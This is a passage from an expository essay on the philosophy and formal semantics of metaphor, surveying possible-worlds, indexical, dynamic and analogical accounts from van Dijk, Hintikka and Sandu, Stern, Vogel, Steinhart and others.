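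The second clause requires only one suitable predicate F′, so a metaphor can easily be true. Kwesi's method, by contrast, requires every acceptable paraphrase to be true. If we didn't fix r, a gentle lawyer who swims fast would make "My lawyer is a shark" true. We also need to decide which word is metaphorical before we can apply the condition. Van Dijk observed that a sentence about flowers smiling may describe girls who smile or flowers that blossom. The asterisk goes on "flowers" in the first reading and on "smile" in the second.

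### As if he were a bear

Van Dijk was not fully satisfied with this condition because it ignores the counterfactual side of the metaphor. He expanded "He is a bear" into "He is as strong as if he were a bear", which asserts that Peter is strong and implies that he is not a bear. The ordinary conditional "If he were a bear, he would be strong" leaves open whether Peter is strong and may suggest that he isn't.

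He considered describing this with alternative languages, including one in which "bear" has a region large enough to include Peter, but he warned that this explanation might be too speculative or simply wrong. He then tried another condition, under which "p as if q" is true if p is true, q is false, and q is true in most worlds where p is true. This works fairly well for "the streets are wet as if it had rained", since rain is the usual cause of wet streets. For the metaphor, p is "he is strong" and q is "he is a bear", so Peter would have to be a bear in most worlds where he is strong, which is absurd.

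The last part should be reversed, so that Peter is strong in most worlds where he is a bear. Van Dijk's comments on the rain example partly support this, because he also points out that the streets are wet in most worlds where it rains. The reversed condition would solve the problem of the newborn bear, since "most" allows for exceptions. But "most" would need a definition that works for infinitely many worlds. Peter is also furry in most worlds where he is a bear, so the condition gives a hearer no reason to supply "strong" instead of "furry".

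In the same discussion, van Dijk suggested that a metaphor presupposes a comparison and is neither true nor false when the comparison fails. This conflicts with his main condition, which makes "He is a bear" false if Peter is feeble. The main condition fits ordinary disagreement better, because a colleague who answers the remark about Dana with "No, she isn't" seems to mean that it is false, not that it lacks a truth value.

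### Meaning lines

Hintikka and Sandu presented their theory in *Metaphor and the Varieties of Lexical Meaning* (1990) and expanded it in *Metaphor and other kinds of nonliteral meaning* (1994). They complained that although possible-worlds semantics gives a clear general answer to what a word's meaning is, its practitioners had analysed few actual words. They hoped that analysing metaphor would show how the framework could be applied. According to Lourié and Mitrenina's *Semantics of poetical tropes* (2015), Hintikka and Sandu agreed with Davidson that his view has no reasonable alternative as long as one considers a single world, so they considered several.

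The literal meaning of "shark" picks out the sharks in each of the worlds w1, w2 and w3. We can picture it as what Hintikka and Sandu called a meaning line, which joins these sets. A line that joins Dana in w1 to Dana in w2 identifies one person in two worlds. But Lourié and Mitrenina (2020) explain in *Indirect Meanings in Natural Language and Inconsistent Logic* that a meaning line identifies only some features of the objects, not the objects themselves. The shark in w1 and the shark in w2 can be different fish.

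In a metaphor, similarity determines how the line continues, whether it is similarity of quality, of function or of some other kind. Metonymy uses a word for something connected with what it normally names, so the line follows contiguity, the relation between things that belong together in some way. In "The White House denied the report", for instance, the line leads from a building to the people who work in it.

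Suppose that the relevant similarity between people and sharks is ruthlessness. Dana is ruthless only in w1, Eli is ruthless only in w2, and nobody is ruthless in w3. The two lines for "shark" then look like this:

| World | Literal line | Similarity line, among people | "My lawyer is a shark", as a metaphor |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | the fish that are sharks in w1 | Dana | true |
| w2 | the fish that are sharks in w2 | Eli | false |
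| w3 | the fish that are sharks in w3 | nobody | false |

Once the line is in place, the usual rule applies, and the sentence is true in a world if Dana belongs to the set for that world. Hintikka and Sandu therefore saw no need for a special kind of metaphorical truth, since the metaphor is true in "the normal gardenvariety sense". They conceded that people who use a metaphor don't normally ask whether it is true. That may be right for a poem, but the question does arise in the dispute about Dana.

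The table does not show which sharks Dana has to resemble. If she had to resemble the sharks of her own world, she could not be a shark in a world where sharks are placid, however ruthless she was. This is Searle's gorilla problem again. A line between worlds avoids this problem if it starts in a world where sharks are as ruthless as people imagine and runs from there to the people in w1, w2 and w3.

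Engstrøm (1996), in *Metaforer og lighed*, made a similar point without using meaning lines. Suppose a speaker accepts "Richard is a gorilla" because she thinks gorillas are violent, then learns that they are shy. She may conclude that her belief about Richard was correct but her grounds for it were mistaken, because the resemblance never existed. Or she may stipulate that the metaphor concerns fictional, violent gorillas and keep the comparison. Engstrøm regarded the second choice as creating a similarity, and concluded that neither comparison nor creation covers every interpretation. In Hintikka and Sandu's framework, the speaker's two choices could correspond to meaning lines that start in different worlds.

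The drawback of this flexibility is that the theory must also specify the starting world. Engstrøm made the corresponding objection to Searle. In a community that knows both the old gorilla myths and the real biology, Searle's principle would let a hearer conclude either that Richard is violent or that he is shy.

### Mappings without similarity

According to Lourié and Mitrenina, Engstrøm criticised Hintikka and Sandu in 2001, arguing that some metaphors rest on mappings rather than similarity. He meant mappings in the sense of the linguist George Lakoff, for whom metaphor is a way of thinking about one domain in terms of another. "Their marriage is at a crossroads" may be such a case. A marriage doesn't look or behave much like a traveller, but the remark makes sense once we match the couple with travellers, their life together with a journey and a decision with a junction.

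Even if the match reveals a similarity of structure, that similarity doesn't explain how the hearer found the match. Engstrøm accepted that his objection leaves the logic of meaning lines intact and that the framework can also handle mappings. He is right on this point, because a meaning line is a function from worlds to sets, and the semantics works the same way whether similarity or a mapping picks out the sets.

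For the same reason, the semantics allows far too many lines. Some function puts Dana in the set for "teapot" in every world, and along that line "My lawyer is a teapot" is always true. Lourié and Mitrenina (2019), in *The role of truth-values in indirect meanings*, make the related point that a sentence with an indirect meaning is always true in some possible worlds, so the meaning line has to single out the one relevant connection among infinitely many. Neither "similarity" nor "mapping" is specific enough to do that, and choosing the relevant resemblance needs a separate theory.

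### A break with standard semantics?

Lourié and Mitrenina argue that Hintikka and Sandu broke with the possible-worlds semantics of Richard Montague and David Lewis, though Hintikka and Sandu thought they were extending it. The dispute concerns Gottlob Frege's assumption that a sentence denotes its truth value. The logician Roman Suszko wrote this assumption as an axiom, (p ↔ q) → (p ≡ q), meaning that two sentences with the same truth value have the same denotation. He proposed instead that sentences denote situations, so that two true sentences can denote different situations, though sentences about the same situation still have the same truth value.

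Lourié and Mitrenina rest part of their case on a line by Boris Pasternak about feeding "a flock of keys" from the hand, which describes playing the piano. They point out that this line and "I was playing the piano" have the same truth value but different meanings. The same can be true of literal sentences. "Dana is a pilot" and "Eli is a pilot" are both true in w1, but they have different meanings. Montague and Lewis can account for this because the two sentences differ in truth value in w2 and therefore have different intensions. Sharing a truth value in one world is not a problem for a theory that identifies meanings by truth values across all worlds.

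Another argument uses the philosopher Hilary Putnam's result that one can reassign what the words of a language refer to without changing the truth value of any sentence in any world. A sentence about a cat on a mat, for example, can become one about a cherry on a tree. Lourié and Mitrenina regard this result as devastating for Montague's semantics but harmless to meaning lines, because calling a cat a cherry may be a metaphor. "Little Cherry" is a popular Russian name for cats, since a kitten rolled up in a ball looks like a cherry. But this one example does not show that the result is harmless, because Putnam's method also permits reassignments between things that don't resemble each other. If all of those counted as metaphors, the theory could not exclude the teapot.

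Lourié and Mitrenina add an argument from substitution in their 2020 paper. Someone calls a manager an Egyptian cobra and then says "The Egyptian cobra has gone to a meeting" instead of "My boss has gone to a meeting". A listener who thinks the boss is an angel will reject the substitution, and from this they infer that sentences with indirect meanings don't denote truth values. But the same listener would also reject the literal sentence "The worst manager in the company has gone to a meeting". The speaker and listener disagree about whether the description fits the boss, and standard semantics can easily account for that.

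### When a metaphor and its paraphrase share an intension

A better objection is that intensions are too coarse to capture some differences in meaning, a problem Lewis had already noticed with tautologies. If the similarity line for "shark" picks out exactly the merciless people in each world, then "My lawyer is a shark" and "My lawyer is merciless" have the same intension. A theory that identifies meaning with intension must then treat the metaphor and its paraphrase as synonyms.

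Van Dijk's "as if" analysis can also give different metaphors the same meaning. If each animal contributes only the property "strong", then "He is a bear" and "He is a horse" mean exactly the same, which few speakers would accept. Van Dijk noted that other cultures might compare a strong man to a horse, a bison or a gorilla, and was glad that his analysis could explain why several metaphors assert the same fact.

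This causes no problem for entailment, but it matters more for reports of what people think. Chris may believe that Dana is merciless without ever thinking of her as a shark, so "Chris believes that Dana is merciless" could be true while "Chris believes that Dana is a shark" is false. Suszko's situations do not obviously help. The metaphor could denote the situation in which Dana is merciless, but then the paraphrase denotes it too. If the metaphor instead denotes a situation in which she is a fish, it is no longer about her character.

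Lourié and Mitrenina argue that Hintikka and Sandu merely restated Aristotle's view of metaphor as comparison in modern terms and did not explain why poetry resists paraphrase. On their own view, calling the boss a cobra identifies her with a snake while everyone remembers that she isn't one, and experiencing this contradiction is the flash of insight that Davidson described. In classical logic, however, a contradiction entails every sentence. If the boss is a woman, then either she is a woman or the poet Nikolai Gumilev was a bad poet. If she is also a cobra, and so not a woman, it follows that Gumilev was a bad poet. To block such proofs, Lourié and Mitrenina adopt a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not entail every sentence.

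This may describe the experience of reading a poem, but the truth conditions do not require it. A meaning line lets "cobra" apply to spiteful people, so no contradiction arises. Lourié and Mitrenina accept that a consistent interpretation is always available, although they compare it to an autopsy. On their own account, someone who understands the cobra sentence still decides whether it is true based on what they think of the boss's character.

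A more modest repair is to treat the meaning of a metaphor as a pair of its literal and metaphorical intensions. "He is a bear" and "He is a horse" then differ in the literal member even if both convey strength. The metaphor about Dana differs from its paraphrase in the same way. Literal intensions alone distinguish all absurd sentences equally well, but the pair would also separate metaphors from sentences with no apt reading, which would lack the metaphorical member.

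Pairing a sentence's literal intension with a metaphorical one doesn't explain where the metaphorical one comes from. "Napa is a violin" and "Napa is a fiddle" have the same literal intension, and Hintikka and Sandu's similarity lines for the two words would start from the same instruments. If the sentences convey different things about Napa, the similarity must depend partly on the word itself. Van Dijk's selection function can allow for this because it takes words as input, but Hintikka and Sandu would have to make their lines depend on the word as well.

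## How can one metaphor say different things in different contexts?

Shakespeare compared several of his characters to the sun, and Bezuidenhout (2001) points out in *Metaphor and What is Said* that he said something different each time. The besotted Romeo praises Juliet as a rising sun, while Richard II is a setting sun whose fall promises storms and unrest. A meaning line could connect the sun to either kind of person, so a theory also has to explain how context determines which is meant. Some philosophers have modelled the explanation on words like "I", whose reference plainly depends on context.

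### Character and content

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* gives the example of Fred and Wilma, who each say "I am female". They use the same words with the same dictionary meaning, yet Fred says something false and Wilma says something true. The philosopher David Kaplan explained this by distinguishing two kinds of meaning, character and content. The character of "I" is a rule that takes a context and returns its speaker. The sentence therefore has the content that Fred is female in Fred's context, and that Wilma is female in Wilma's. Each content is true in some worlds and false in others.

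The context and the world have to be separate inputs. Suppose Fred says, "I might have been silent today." This is true if there is a world in which Fred is silent. He isn't speaking in that world, so we can't identify who "I" refers to by looking for the speaker there. We identify Fred from the context in which he actually speaks, and the content is still about him when we consider other worlds.

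Most predicates have a less interesting character. In Kaplan's system, "is a pilot" has the same content whoever says it and wherever they are.

### Stern's hidden operator

The philosopher Josef Stern argued in *Metaphor in Context* (2000) that metaphors have a character that can give them different contents in different contexts. He proposed an unpronounced operator, "Mthat", which attaches to an expression and gives it this kind of character. He modelled it on Kaplan's "Dthat", which turns a description such as "the man drinking a martini" into a term that contributes only a particular man to the content, as "I" contributes Fred when Fred is speaking.

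Read as a metaphor, "Juliet is the sun" has the underlying form "Juliet is Mthat['the sun']". In a given context, the operator Mthat returns the set of properties that the people in the conversation presuppose to go with the sun for the purposes of the metaphor. The sentence is then true in a world if Juliet has those properties in that world. People can presuppose something without believing it, as long as they treat it as agreed. So Searle's gorilla metaphor still works among speakers who know what gorillas are really like, if they go along with the animal's old reputation.

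Suppose someone says "Dana is the sun" in two conversations. In the first, colleagues have been complaining about a long winter and saying how much better they feel when the sun comes out. In the second, they have just returned from a desert and are describing how they learned to stay out of the sun. The presupposed property is roughly "benefits those exposed to it" in the first conversation and "harms those exposed to it" in the second. Let w4 be a world in which Dana encourages her junior colleagues and w5 one in which she humiliates them.

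| Context | w4: Dana encourages them | w5: Dana humiliates them |
|---|---|---|
| after the talk about winter | true | false |
| after the talk about the desert | false | true |

Each row is a content, and the two rows together are a small part of the character. The sentence has opposite truth values in the two contexts, even though "the sun" refers to the same star and the facts about Dana are the same. An examiner with a single stored paraphrase of "Dana is the sun" would mark a correct answer wrong in one of the contexts.

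Stern did not claim that grammar determines which properties people presuppose. Bezuidenhout describes one of the mechanisms he suggested, which works like a tailor's book of samples, where the other samples affect whether people notice a cloth's colour or its texture. In Romeo's speech, the sun appears with the moon, two stars, daylight and a lamp, and the contrasts bring out certain features of the sun. The audience then keeps the features that suit a human being, and Juliet in particular.

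In *Metaphor, semantics, and context*, Stern (2008) argues that metaphor belongs to semantics, even though so much depends on context, because speakers know a metaphor's character simply by knowing the language. The character is a rule for getting from presuppositions to a content. Knowledge of the particular presuppositions comes from elsewhere, just as knowing the word "I" does not tell anyone who is speaking.

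### The contextualist objections

Bezuidenhout, a contextualist, agrees with Stern that the speaker of a metaphor directly says something true or false and that what is said varies with context, but she sees no need for a hidden operator. People already adjust the meanings of words in loose talk. Someone who says "It is silent in this house" usually allows for a humming refrigerator, and on a street that has just been under fire, "silent" may exclude only gunfire and explosions. The hearer forms a concept for the occasion, and Bezuidenhout thinks hearers of "Juliet is the sun" do the same.

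Stern's main evidence for the operator came from sentences that leave out a repeated phrase:

- The biggest ball of gas in the solar system is the sun, and Juliet is too.
- Juliet is the sun, and Antony is too.

The first sentence sounds terrible. The second is merely odd if the speaker means different things about Juliet and Antony. According to Stern, the first mixes a literal character with a metaphorical one, whereas the second keeps the same character and changes only the content.

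Bezuidenhout found the same pattern without any metaphor. "It is silent in this soundproof chamber, and in this house too" sounds wrong if "silent" is strict for the chamber and loose for the house. A sentence that applies two different loose standards to a house and a street sounds less wrong. Nobody would infer from this that "silent" has two characters. *Metaphors and demonstratives* (Camp 2005) argues that all of Stern's constraints on interpretation can be overridden. For instance, the sentence about two people improves if we add "but in their own ways".

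Gentile (2013), in *Talking Metaphors*, compared this with "may", a word that seems ambiguous. "Mark may leave tomorrow, and Jim may too" can't mean that Mark has permission to leave and Jim might leave, even if we add "but in different ways". A similar addition does make "Quine demolished Carnap's house, and he demolished his argument too" acceptable, although the sentence mixes literal and metaphorical uses. If the mixture broke a rule of grammar, as Stern held, the addition shouldn't help here either. These examples remove most of the support that the omitted phrases gave to the operator.

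Another of Stern's arguments is harder to dismiss. Suppose Paris rejects Romeo's claim but concedes that Juliet *might have been* the sun. He means that she might have had the properties Romeo had in mind, not whatever properties people would associate with the sun in some other world. Fred's "I" likewise keeps referring to Fred. Bezuidenhout replied that Paris and Romeo must be talking about the same property if they really disagree, so no operator is needed. She also offered a counterexample, "The shrinking violet might have been more gregarious", which can be about either Susie, who is actually shy, or whoever is the shrinking violet in the other world. But "shrinking violet" could mean a shy person on both readings, so the example shows only that the person varies, not that the property does. Stern's observation therefore stands, even if his operator isn't needed to explain it.

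The Mthat operator also raises problems. "That old gin-soaked rag needs to be wrung out" can be about a cloth or an alcoholic. Stern did not want to call the sentence ambiguous, so he held that there are two sentences that sound the same, one containing Mthat. Bezuidenhout objected that this makes the difference between literal and metaphorical use far too sharp. Catherine Wearing, whom Gentile quotes, added that Mthat belongs to no known grammatical category, though it has to attach to nouns, verbs, adverbs and whole sentences. Gentile counted five metaphorical forms for "Juliet is the sun" alone, depending on where the operator goes.

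Gentile also pointed to metaphors used to refer to their subject, such as "The spring awakes the flowers", said of a student revolt. Mthat returns properties, but here the metaphorical phrase has to refer to the students. Stern responded by applying Dthat as well, so that the phrase refers to those who have the metaphorical properties. Gentile thought this too complicated, but it does give the sentence the right truth conditions.

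Stern's more general reply to the contextualists was that literal interpretation is relatively independent of context, so they should not place literal and metaphorical uses on one scale. The example of "silent" counts against this. In a paper on live and dead metaphors, Stern also argued that pragmatics cannot explain how metaphors live and die, and that there must be metaphorical expressions as well as metaphorical uses. A contextualist could reply that a concept formed for one occasion becomes a dictionary sense when enough people repeat it. The table for "Dana is the sun" is the same on both views, because they disagree about whether grammar contains the rule, not about which properties Dana must have.

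### The kind of property under discussion

Leezenberg's *Metaphor, Minimalism, and Semantic Generality* (2018) also builds on Kaplan but does not use Mthat. "John is doing well" expresses one thing after "healthwise" and another after "financially". Leezenberg calls the kind of property under discussion the thematic dimension, and the context supplies it when no adverb does. "John is a wolf" is false in the dimension of biological classification, but in the dimension of personality it is true if John is, for instance, cruel, and false if he is cowardly instead.

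The dimension stays the same in "John is not a wolf", "Perhaps John is a wolf" and "If John is a wolf, we'd better keep an eye on him". Presuppositions behave the same way, as "Dana has stopped smoking" and "Dana hasn't stopped smoking" both presuppose that she used to smoke. Leezenberg concludes that the speaker presupposes the dimension and asserts the property. He objects that Stern counted the properties themselves as presupposed and so could not separate what is presupposed from what is asserted. The objection seems unfair, because on Stern's theory people presuppose only that a property is associated with the sun, and the claim that Juliet has it is still new information.

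Thematic dimensions explain why nobody who hears that John is a wolf thinks of fur. They are less useful for explaining why a metaphor conveys one character trait rather than another. Both conversations about Dana concern the way she treats people, so they share a dimension, but the metaphor has opposite contents in them. Even narrowing the dimension to "whether exposure to her is harmful" would not determine whether the sun stands for harm or benefit, whereas Stern's presuppositions do.

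Leezenberg also argues against the view that hearers infer metaphorical meanings in the way they infer implicatures, which a speaker can withdraw without contradiction. The Dutch novelist W.F. Hermans, who had called his former publisher a vulture, later denied it on the grounds that vultures are high-flyers. Leezenberg observes that this only replaces one metaphorical reading with another and doesn't withdraw the insult. But whether a metaphorical meaning can be withdrawn varies, and some can be withdrawn completely. In Bezuidenhout's example, someone says of a surgeon, "He is a butcher", and then explains that he has a second job at the abattoir.

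Evidence from other languages is similarly mixed. According to Leezenberg, in English, calling someone's words "sweet" means they are pleasant, but in Chinese it means they are specious. Calling John a fox means he is sly in English, but a malicious spirit in Japanese. Leezenberg takes such differences as evidence for language-specific rules. That is plausible for "sweet", but the difference for "fox" may instead come from what Japanese and English speakers believe about foxes.

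### When context fixes the circumstances

Gentile uses thematic dimensions too, but places them at Kaplan's second step. On his view, the context fixes both the content and the circumstances in which we evaluate it. These circumstances consist of a world, a time and a dimension, so the set of things to which the predicate applies can change while the content of the metaphor stays the same.

His example is "This painting is grey". If visitors to an exhibition are discussing the artist's colours, the sentence is true of a painting of a grey circle. If they are discussing the mood of a depressing picture, it is true if the picture is bleak, whatever its colours. Writing θ for the dimension, we can put the rule like this:

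"This painting is grey" is true at (w, t, θ) if and only if the painting counts as grey in w at time t with respect to θ.

Sometimes the speaker names the dimension, as in "Kripke is the Bobby Fischer *of philosophy*".

Keeping the content constant makes belief reports hard to explain. "Juliet is the sun" has the same content for Romeo as it would for someone who thought she was literally a star, but the two believe very different things. Gentile therefore gives the verb "believes" an extra argument for the dimension, which the reporter adopts from Romeo. This produces the right results, but Romeo now believes a content paired with a dimension, and these pairs vary as much as Stern's contents do.

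Gentile makes better use of the dimension to explain denials. In Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, Raskolnikov confesses to a murder by saying that he only killed a louse, and Sonya protests that it was a human being. She refuses to let him describe a woman that way at all, but she isn't denying that he killed anyone or that the victim was contemptible. Someone who said "You didn't kill the louse" would accept the description and deny the killing. An examiner who asks a model whether Sonya disagrees with Raskolnikov should therefore also ask what she disagrees with. But Stern or a contextualist could draw the same distinction, so it doesn't show that the dimension belongs to the circumstances.

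### How a metaphor changes what follows

When the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein returned to Cambridge, the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote that God had arrived and that he had met "him" on the train. Leezenberg uses this example to show that a sentence can depend on an earlier metaphor, since the reader needs the first sentence to understand who "him" is. The rules described so far apply to one sentence at a time. Vogel's *Dynamic Semantics for Metaphor* gives a system in which the interpretation of each sentence is the starting point for interpreting the next.

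Vogel presents this account as a more concrete version of the idea behind meaning lines. It uses possible worlds in an unusual way, treating each world as a sense of a predicate. "Library" applies to certain things in one sense and to other things in another. The senses in a set L are literal, and the rest, in a set N, are nonliteral. This classification is relative to a predicate, so the same world can be literal for one word and nonliteral for another.

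An interpretation function, I, records what each predicate applies to in each sense. We can write it as a list of triples, each with a predicate, a sense and a thing. Suppose that "library" has a literal sense, *lit*, and that a listener knows about the town library and knows that Leslie works on the same floor:

I₀ = {⟨library, *lit*, the town library⟩, ⟨on our floor, *lit*, Leslie⟩}

A colleague now says, "Leslie is a library", meaning that she is a store of knowledge. The listener can treat this as a claim to test or accept it as new information. Testing leaves I₀ unchanged. Accepting it adds Leslie to "library" at a nonliteral sense, which we can call *know*:

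I₁ = I₀ ∪ {⟨library, *know*, Leslie⟩}

If the sense is new, unrelated predicates keep their old extensions in it, and the lists above omit these copied extensions. The colleague continues, "So there is a library on our floor." To test this sentence, the listener looks for something that is a library in the sense *know* and is literally on the floor. Nothing meets both conditions in I₀, but Leslie does in I₁. The table adds another nonliteral sense, *lend*, for people who lend things out.

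| Sense of "library" | Applies to, before | Applies to, after | "There is a library on our floor", after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *lit* | the town library | the town library | false |
| *know* | nothing | Leslie | true |
| *lend* | nothing | nothing | false |

Vogel added these separate senses because an earlier version of the system had only one nonliteral extension for each predicate. It could not distinguish calling Leslie knowledgeable from calling her a lender.

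### Why an accepted first use is always true

"Leslie is a library" is true in the sense *know* if the list contains ⟨library, *know*, Leslie⟩. Accepting the sentence adds this triple to the list, so an accepted first use cannot be false. Vogel regards this as a correct description of new metaphors. Later uses can be false, because a listener may test them against the list. If a listener tests "Robin is a library" in the sense *know*, it fails because the list does not contain ⟨library, *know*, Robin⟩.

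The result is reasonable if a first use works like a definition by example. But the sentence's truth then depends on the listener's decision rather than on Leslie. It is true if the listener accepts it, even if Leslie is completely ignorant, and false if the listener tests it, however much Leslie knows. In contrast, people who argue about whether Dana is a shark bring up what she did last year.

Vogel's system has no condition for belonging to the new sense, so we can't tell from one listed member whether Robin belongs too. Stern's theory could supply the condition. If the context associates libraries with knowledge, the listener can add everyone who is knowledgeable and no one else. Because Vogel uses worlds as senses, we would then need a second set of worlds to represent who is knowledgeable in different circumstances.

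### Dead metaphors

A metaphor dies when people come to treat its meaning as literal. In Vogel's system, the sense moves from N to L and nothing else has to change. If everyone began calling knowledgeable people libraries, *know* would become a literal sense of "library", and it would still apply to Leslie. This can also happen gradually, because a listener can rank senses by how lively they seem.

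This gives a formal answer to Davidson's argument about "He was burned up", since the phrase could have applied to very angry people all along and only its classification changed. It also fits Vogel's view that the boundary between literal and figurative is arbitrary and that different people may draw it differently. The system does not explain why people stop picturing smoke or why some metaphors die while others stay alive.

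### Negation

Vogel has a hunch that a new sense cannot arise under negation. In one of Vogel's examples, someone who hears "Leslie is not a newt" without any earlier talk of newts doesn't seem to learn a new sense of "newt". A metaphor can still appear under negation if its sense already exists, so after the first exchange a colleague can sensibly say, "Robin is not a library."

The formal rules provide a further reason. Vogel makes negation static, so that it only tests the existing list and adds nothing to it. If a listener could accept a new metaphor inside a negation, interpreting "Leslie is not a newt" would add Leslie to a new sense of "newt". That would make "Leslie is a newt" true and its negation false, and the same would happen with every new metaphor under negation.

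Donne's "No man is an island" is a problem for the hunch. Readers can understand it without having heard anyone call a person an island, and they seem to work out the sense from the denial. Vogel's system cannot represent this directly because it creates a sense by giving it a first member, and Donne says this sense has no members. A rule that defined the sense by a property, such as not depending on anyone, would allow it to have no members.

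### Choosing the sense

Vogel acknowledges that the system has no rule for choosing the sense. A speaker may indicate it, as in "Leslie is a fox in the cleverness sense of the term". Otherwise, the logic does not determine whether the listener should put Leslie under *know* or *lend*.

The system also does not determine which other predicates a metaphor changes. A listener who accepts "Leslie is a fox" may believe that foxes are mammals and like to steal chickens. Leslie is already a mammal, so "mammal" can stay as it is. But the listener might extend "likes to steal chickens" to her in a nonliteral sense that matches the new sense of "fox". Vogel assumes that a program that compares the structure of two domains will supply the list of predicates to extend.

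## How can an analogy make a metaphor true?

Vogel left the comparison of two domains to a separate program. In *Analogical Truth Conditions for Metaphors*, the philosopher Eric Steinhart (1994) made such a comparison part of the truth conditions. On his theory, "Juliet is the sun" is true if Juliet has the same position in one arrangement of things as the sun has in another.

### Black's systems and Kittay's fields

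The theory goes back to the philosopher Max Black, who held that a metaphor connects two systems of ideas, not just two things. Black (1977), in *More about metaphor*, treated the source as a system of associated claims. For "My lawyer is a shark", these might include that sharks hunt and that they go for weakened prey. The speaker applies matching claims to the lawyer, which emphasises some of her features and suppresses others. Black thought the most interesting metaphors create a similarity in this way rather than report one that already existed.

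The philosopher Eva Kittay's semantic field theory is an account of where such systems come from. On this theory, a word's meaning depends partly on its relations to other words in the same field, meaning words on the same subject, as "red" depends on the other colour words. "Midwife" belongs in a field with "mother" and "baby". A metaphor arises from the interaction of two analogous fields. In *Generating metaphors from networks* (1994), Steinhart and Kittay formalised the theory and wrote a program to test it. Steinhart then developed truth conditions for metaphors, because he thought writers since Aristotle had linked metaphor to analogy without making the link precise.

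### What an analogy is

An analogy is a triple (S, T, f). S is the source and T is the target. In 1994, Steinhart described them as systems of terms, each with a list of simple statements. In *The Logic of Metaphor* (2001), he moved to possible worlds, and S and T became situations, or parts of worlds. The function f takes items in S to items in T and preserves the relations between them. For all x and y in S and every relation R:

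if R(x, y) holds in S, then R(f(x), f(y)) holds in T.

The item f(x) is the counterpart of x. For example, a function from a system of water pipes to an electrical circuit might map pumps to batteries, pipes to wires and valves to switches. If a pump is connected to a pipe, the corresponding battery must be connected to the corresponding wire.

Few real analogies meet this condition completely. Steinhart therefore accepted a function that preserves as much of the source's structure as possible. He also allowed two items in the source to share a counterpart, although some theorists of analogy require the function to be one-to-one.

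### Juliet and the sun

Steinhart (2005), in *Generating & Interpreting Metaphors with NETMET*, applied the definition to the moment when Juliet appears above Romeo at a window. Romeo says, "It is the east and Juliet is the sun!" The two situations contain these facts:

| Source situation S | Target situation T |
|---|---|
| The sun is a star. | Juliet is a woman. |
| The east is a direction. | The thing she appears at is a window. |
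| The sun appears in the east. | Juliet appears at the window. |

The function f takes the sun to Juliet and the east to the window. (The 2005 paper once states the function in the opposite direction, but its tables run from source to target.) Since the sun appears in the east, Juliet must appear at the window, and she does. The function does not preserve what kind of thing each item is. If it did, Juliet would have to be a star, and the metaphor would be false again.

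Taken literally, "Juliet is the sun" is true if and only if Juliet and the sun are the same thing. The metaphorical condition replaces identity with the counterpart relation:

The sentence "a is b" is metaphorically true if and only if there is an analogy (S, T, f) such that a is in T, b is in S and f(b) = a.

The metaphorical "is" therefore means "is the counterpart of". This fits the claim in the introduction to Wuppuluri and Grayling's *Metaphors and Analogies in Sciences and Humanities* (2022) that the "is" in a metaphor expresses neither identity nor ordinary predication. The same function makes the window the counterpart of the east, which accounts for the other half of Romeo's line. A theory that paraphrases each metaphor separately would miss the connection between the two halves.

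The condition so far leaves out the world in which we evaluate the sentence. In 2001, Steinhart described the metaphorical meaning as a function from worlds to truth values and said that it is neither necessarily true nor necessarily false. The simplest way to get such a function is to require T to be part of the world of evaluation. If Juliet appears at the window in w6 and stays in bed in w7, this analogy makes the metaphor true in w6 but not in w7.

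### Childbirth and thinking

Steinhart's main example comes from Plato's dialogue *Theaetetus*, in which Socrates is a midwife who helps others to give birth to ideas. Steinhart listed facts about childbirth and about thinking, including these:

| Childbirth (S) | Thinking (T) |
|---|---|
| A mother contains a womb. | A student contains a mind. |
| A womb contains a baby. | A mind contains an idea. |
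| A mother produces a baby. | A student produces an idea. |
| A mother gives birth to a baby. | A student expresses an idea. |
| A midwife helps a mother. | A teacher helps a student. |
| A liveborn baby passes a physical test. | A true idea passes a cognitive test. |
| "Liveborn" and "stillborn" are opposites. | "True" and "false" are opposites. |

The function takes mothers to students, wombs to minds, babies to ideas and midwives to teachers. It also takes "liveborn" to "true" and "stillborn" to "false". The source list contains three more statements, which record that we can speak of the mother of the baby, the baby of the mother and the midwife of the mother.

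If we also match the two tests, f preserves eight of the ten source statements. One exception is "A mother gives birth to a baby", because nothing in the list about thinking uses the verb "give birth". The other is "the mother of the baby", because that list does not include "the student of the idea".

### Nouns, genitives, adjectives and verbs

Steinhart counted an analogy as true if every statement about its source and target is true. His truth conditions for metaphors all require a true analogy, but they differ in what the analogy must contain.

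| Type | Example | What the true analogy must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | "Teachers are midwives" | f(midwife) = teacher |
| Genitive | "A student is a mother of ideas" | f(mother) = student, f(baby) = idea, and S has "the mother of the baby" |
| Adjective | "An idea is liveborn" | f(baby) = idea, and S has a statement about liveborn babies |
| Verb | "Students give birth to ideas" | f(mother) = student, f(baby) = idea, and S has "a mother gives birth to a baby" |

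In general, a genitive metaphor "A is the B of C" is true if the analogy f maps B to A and maps some source item D to C, where we can speak of "the B of D". Steinhart's example was "The mind is the womb of ideas". Strictly, his list does not support this example because it lacks "the womb of the baby", but we could easily add that.

The adjective condition has a more serious gap, because it never uses the counterpart of "liveborn". A false idea is the counterpart of a baby as much as a true one is, so it would also count as liveborn. We can fix this by requiring the idea to have the counterpart property, f(liveborn), which is "true". "That idea is stillborn" is then true if and only if the idea is false. Steinhart presumably intended this, since his function pairs the adjectives this way.

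The verb condition has a similar gap. If we add "a mother breastfeeds a baby" to the source, "Students breastfeed ideas" becomes true, whatever students do with their ideas. In 2005, Steinhart seemed to require more. He wrote that "The mind goes through a menstrual cycle" is true if the mind goes through some kind of creativity cycle, and that whether such a cycle exists is a scientific question. So the target needs a matching fact of its own, which for "give birth" could be that students express ideas.

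Longer metaphors reduce to shorter ones. "Students give birth to children of their minds" is true if students give birth to ideas and ideas are children of the mind. As written, the rule would allow one analogy to make the first part true and an unrelated one to make the second part true. To prevent this, we would have to choose the analogy once for the whole sentence.

Despite these gaps, Steinhart's theory improves on the theories that deal only with sentences like "He is a bear". Kwesi attached a metaphorical meaning to the whole sentence, whereas Steinhart derives one from the sentence's grammar and from relations between the things its words stand for. Someone who knows the analogy can therefore understand a new metaphor based on it.

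### "Time is an uncle"

If we drop the requirement that the analogy be true, each truth condition becomes a condition for being meaningful. A metaphor is meaningful if some analogy supports it, and true if some true analogy does. A meaningful metaphor is false if no true analogy supports it. If no analogy supports a metaphor, it is neither true nor false.

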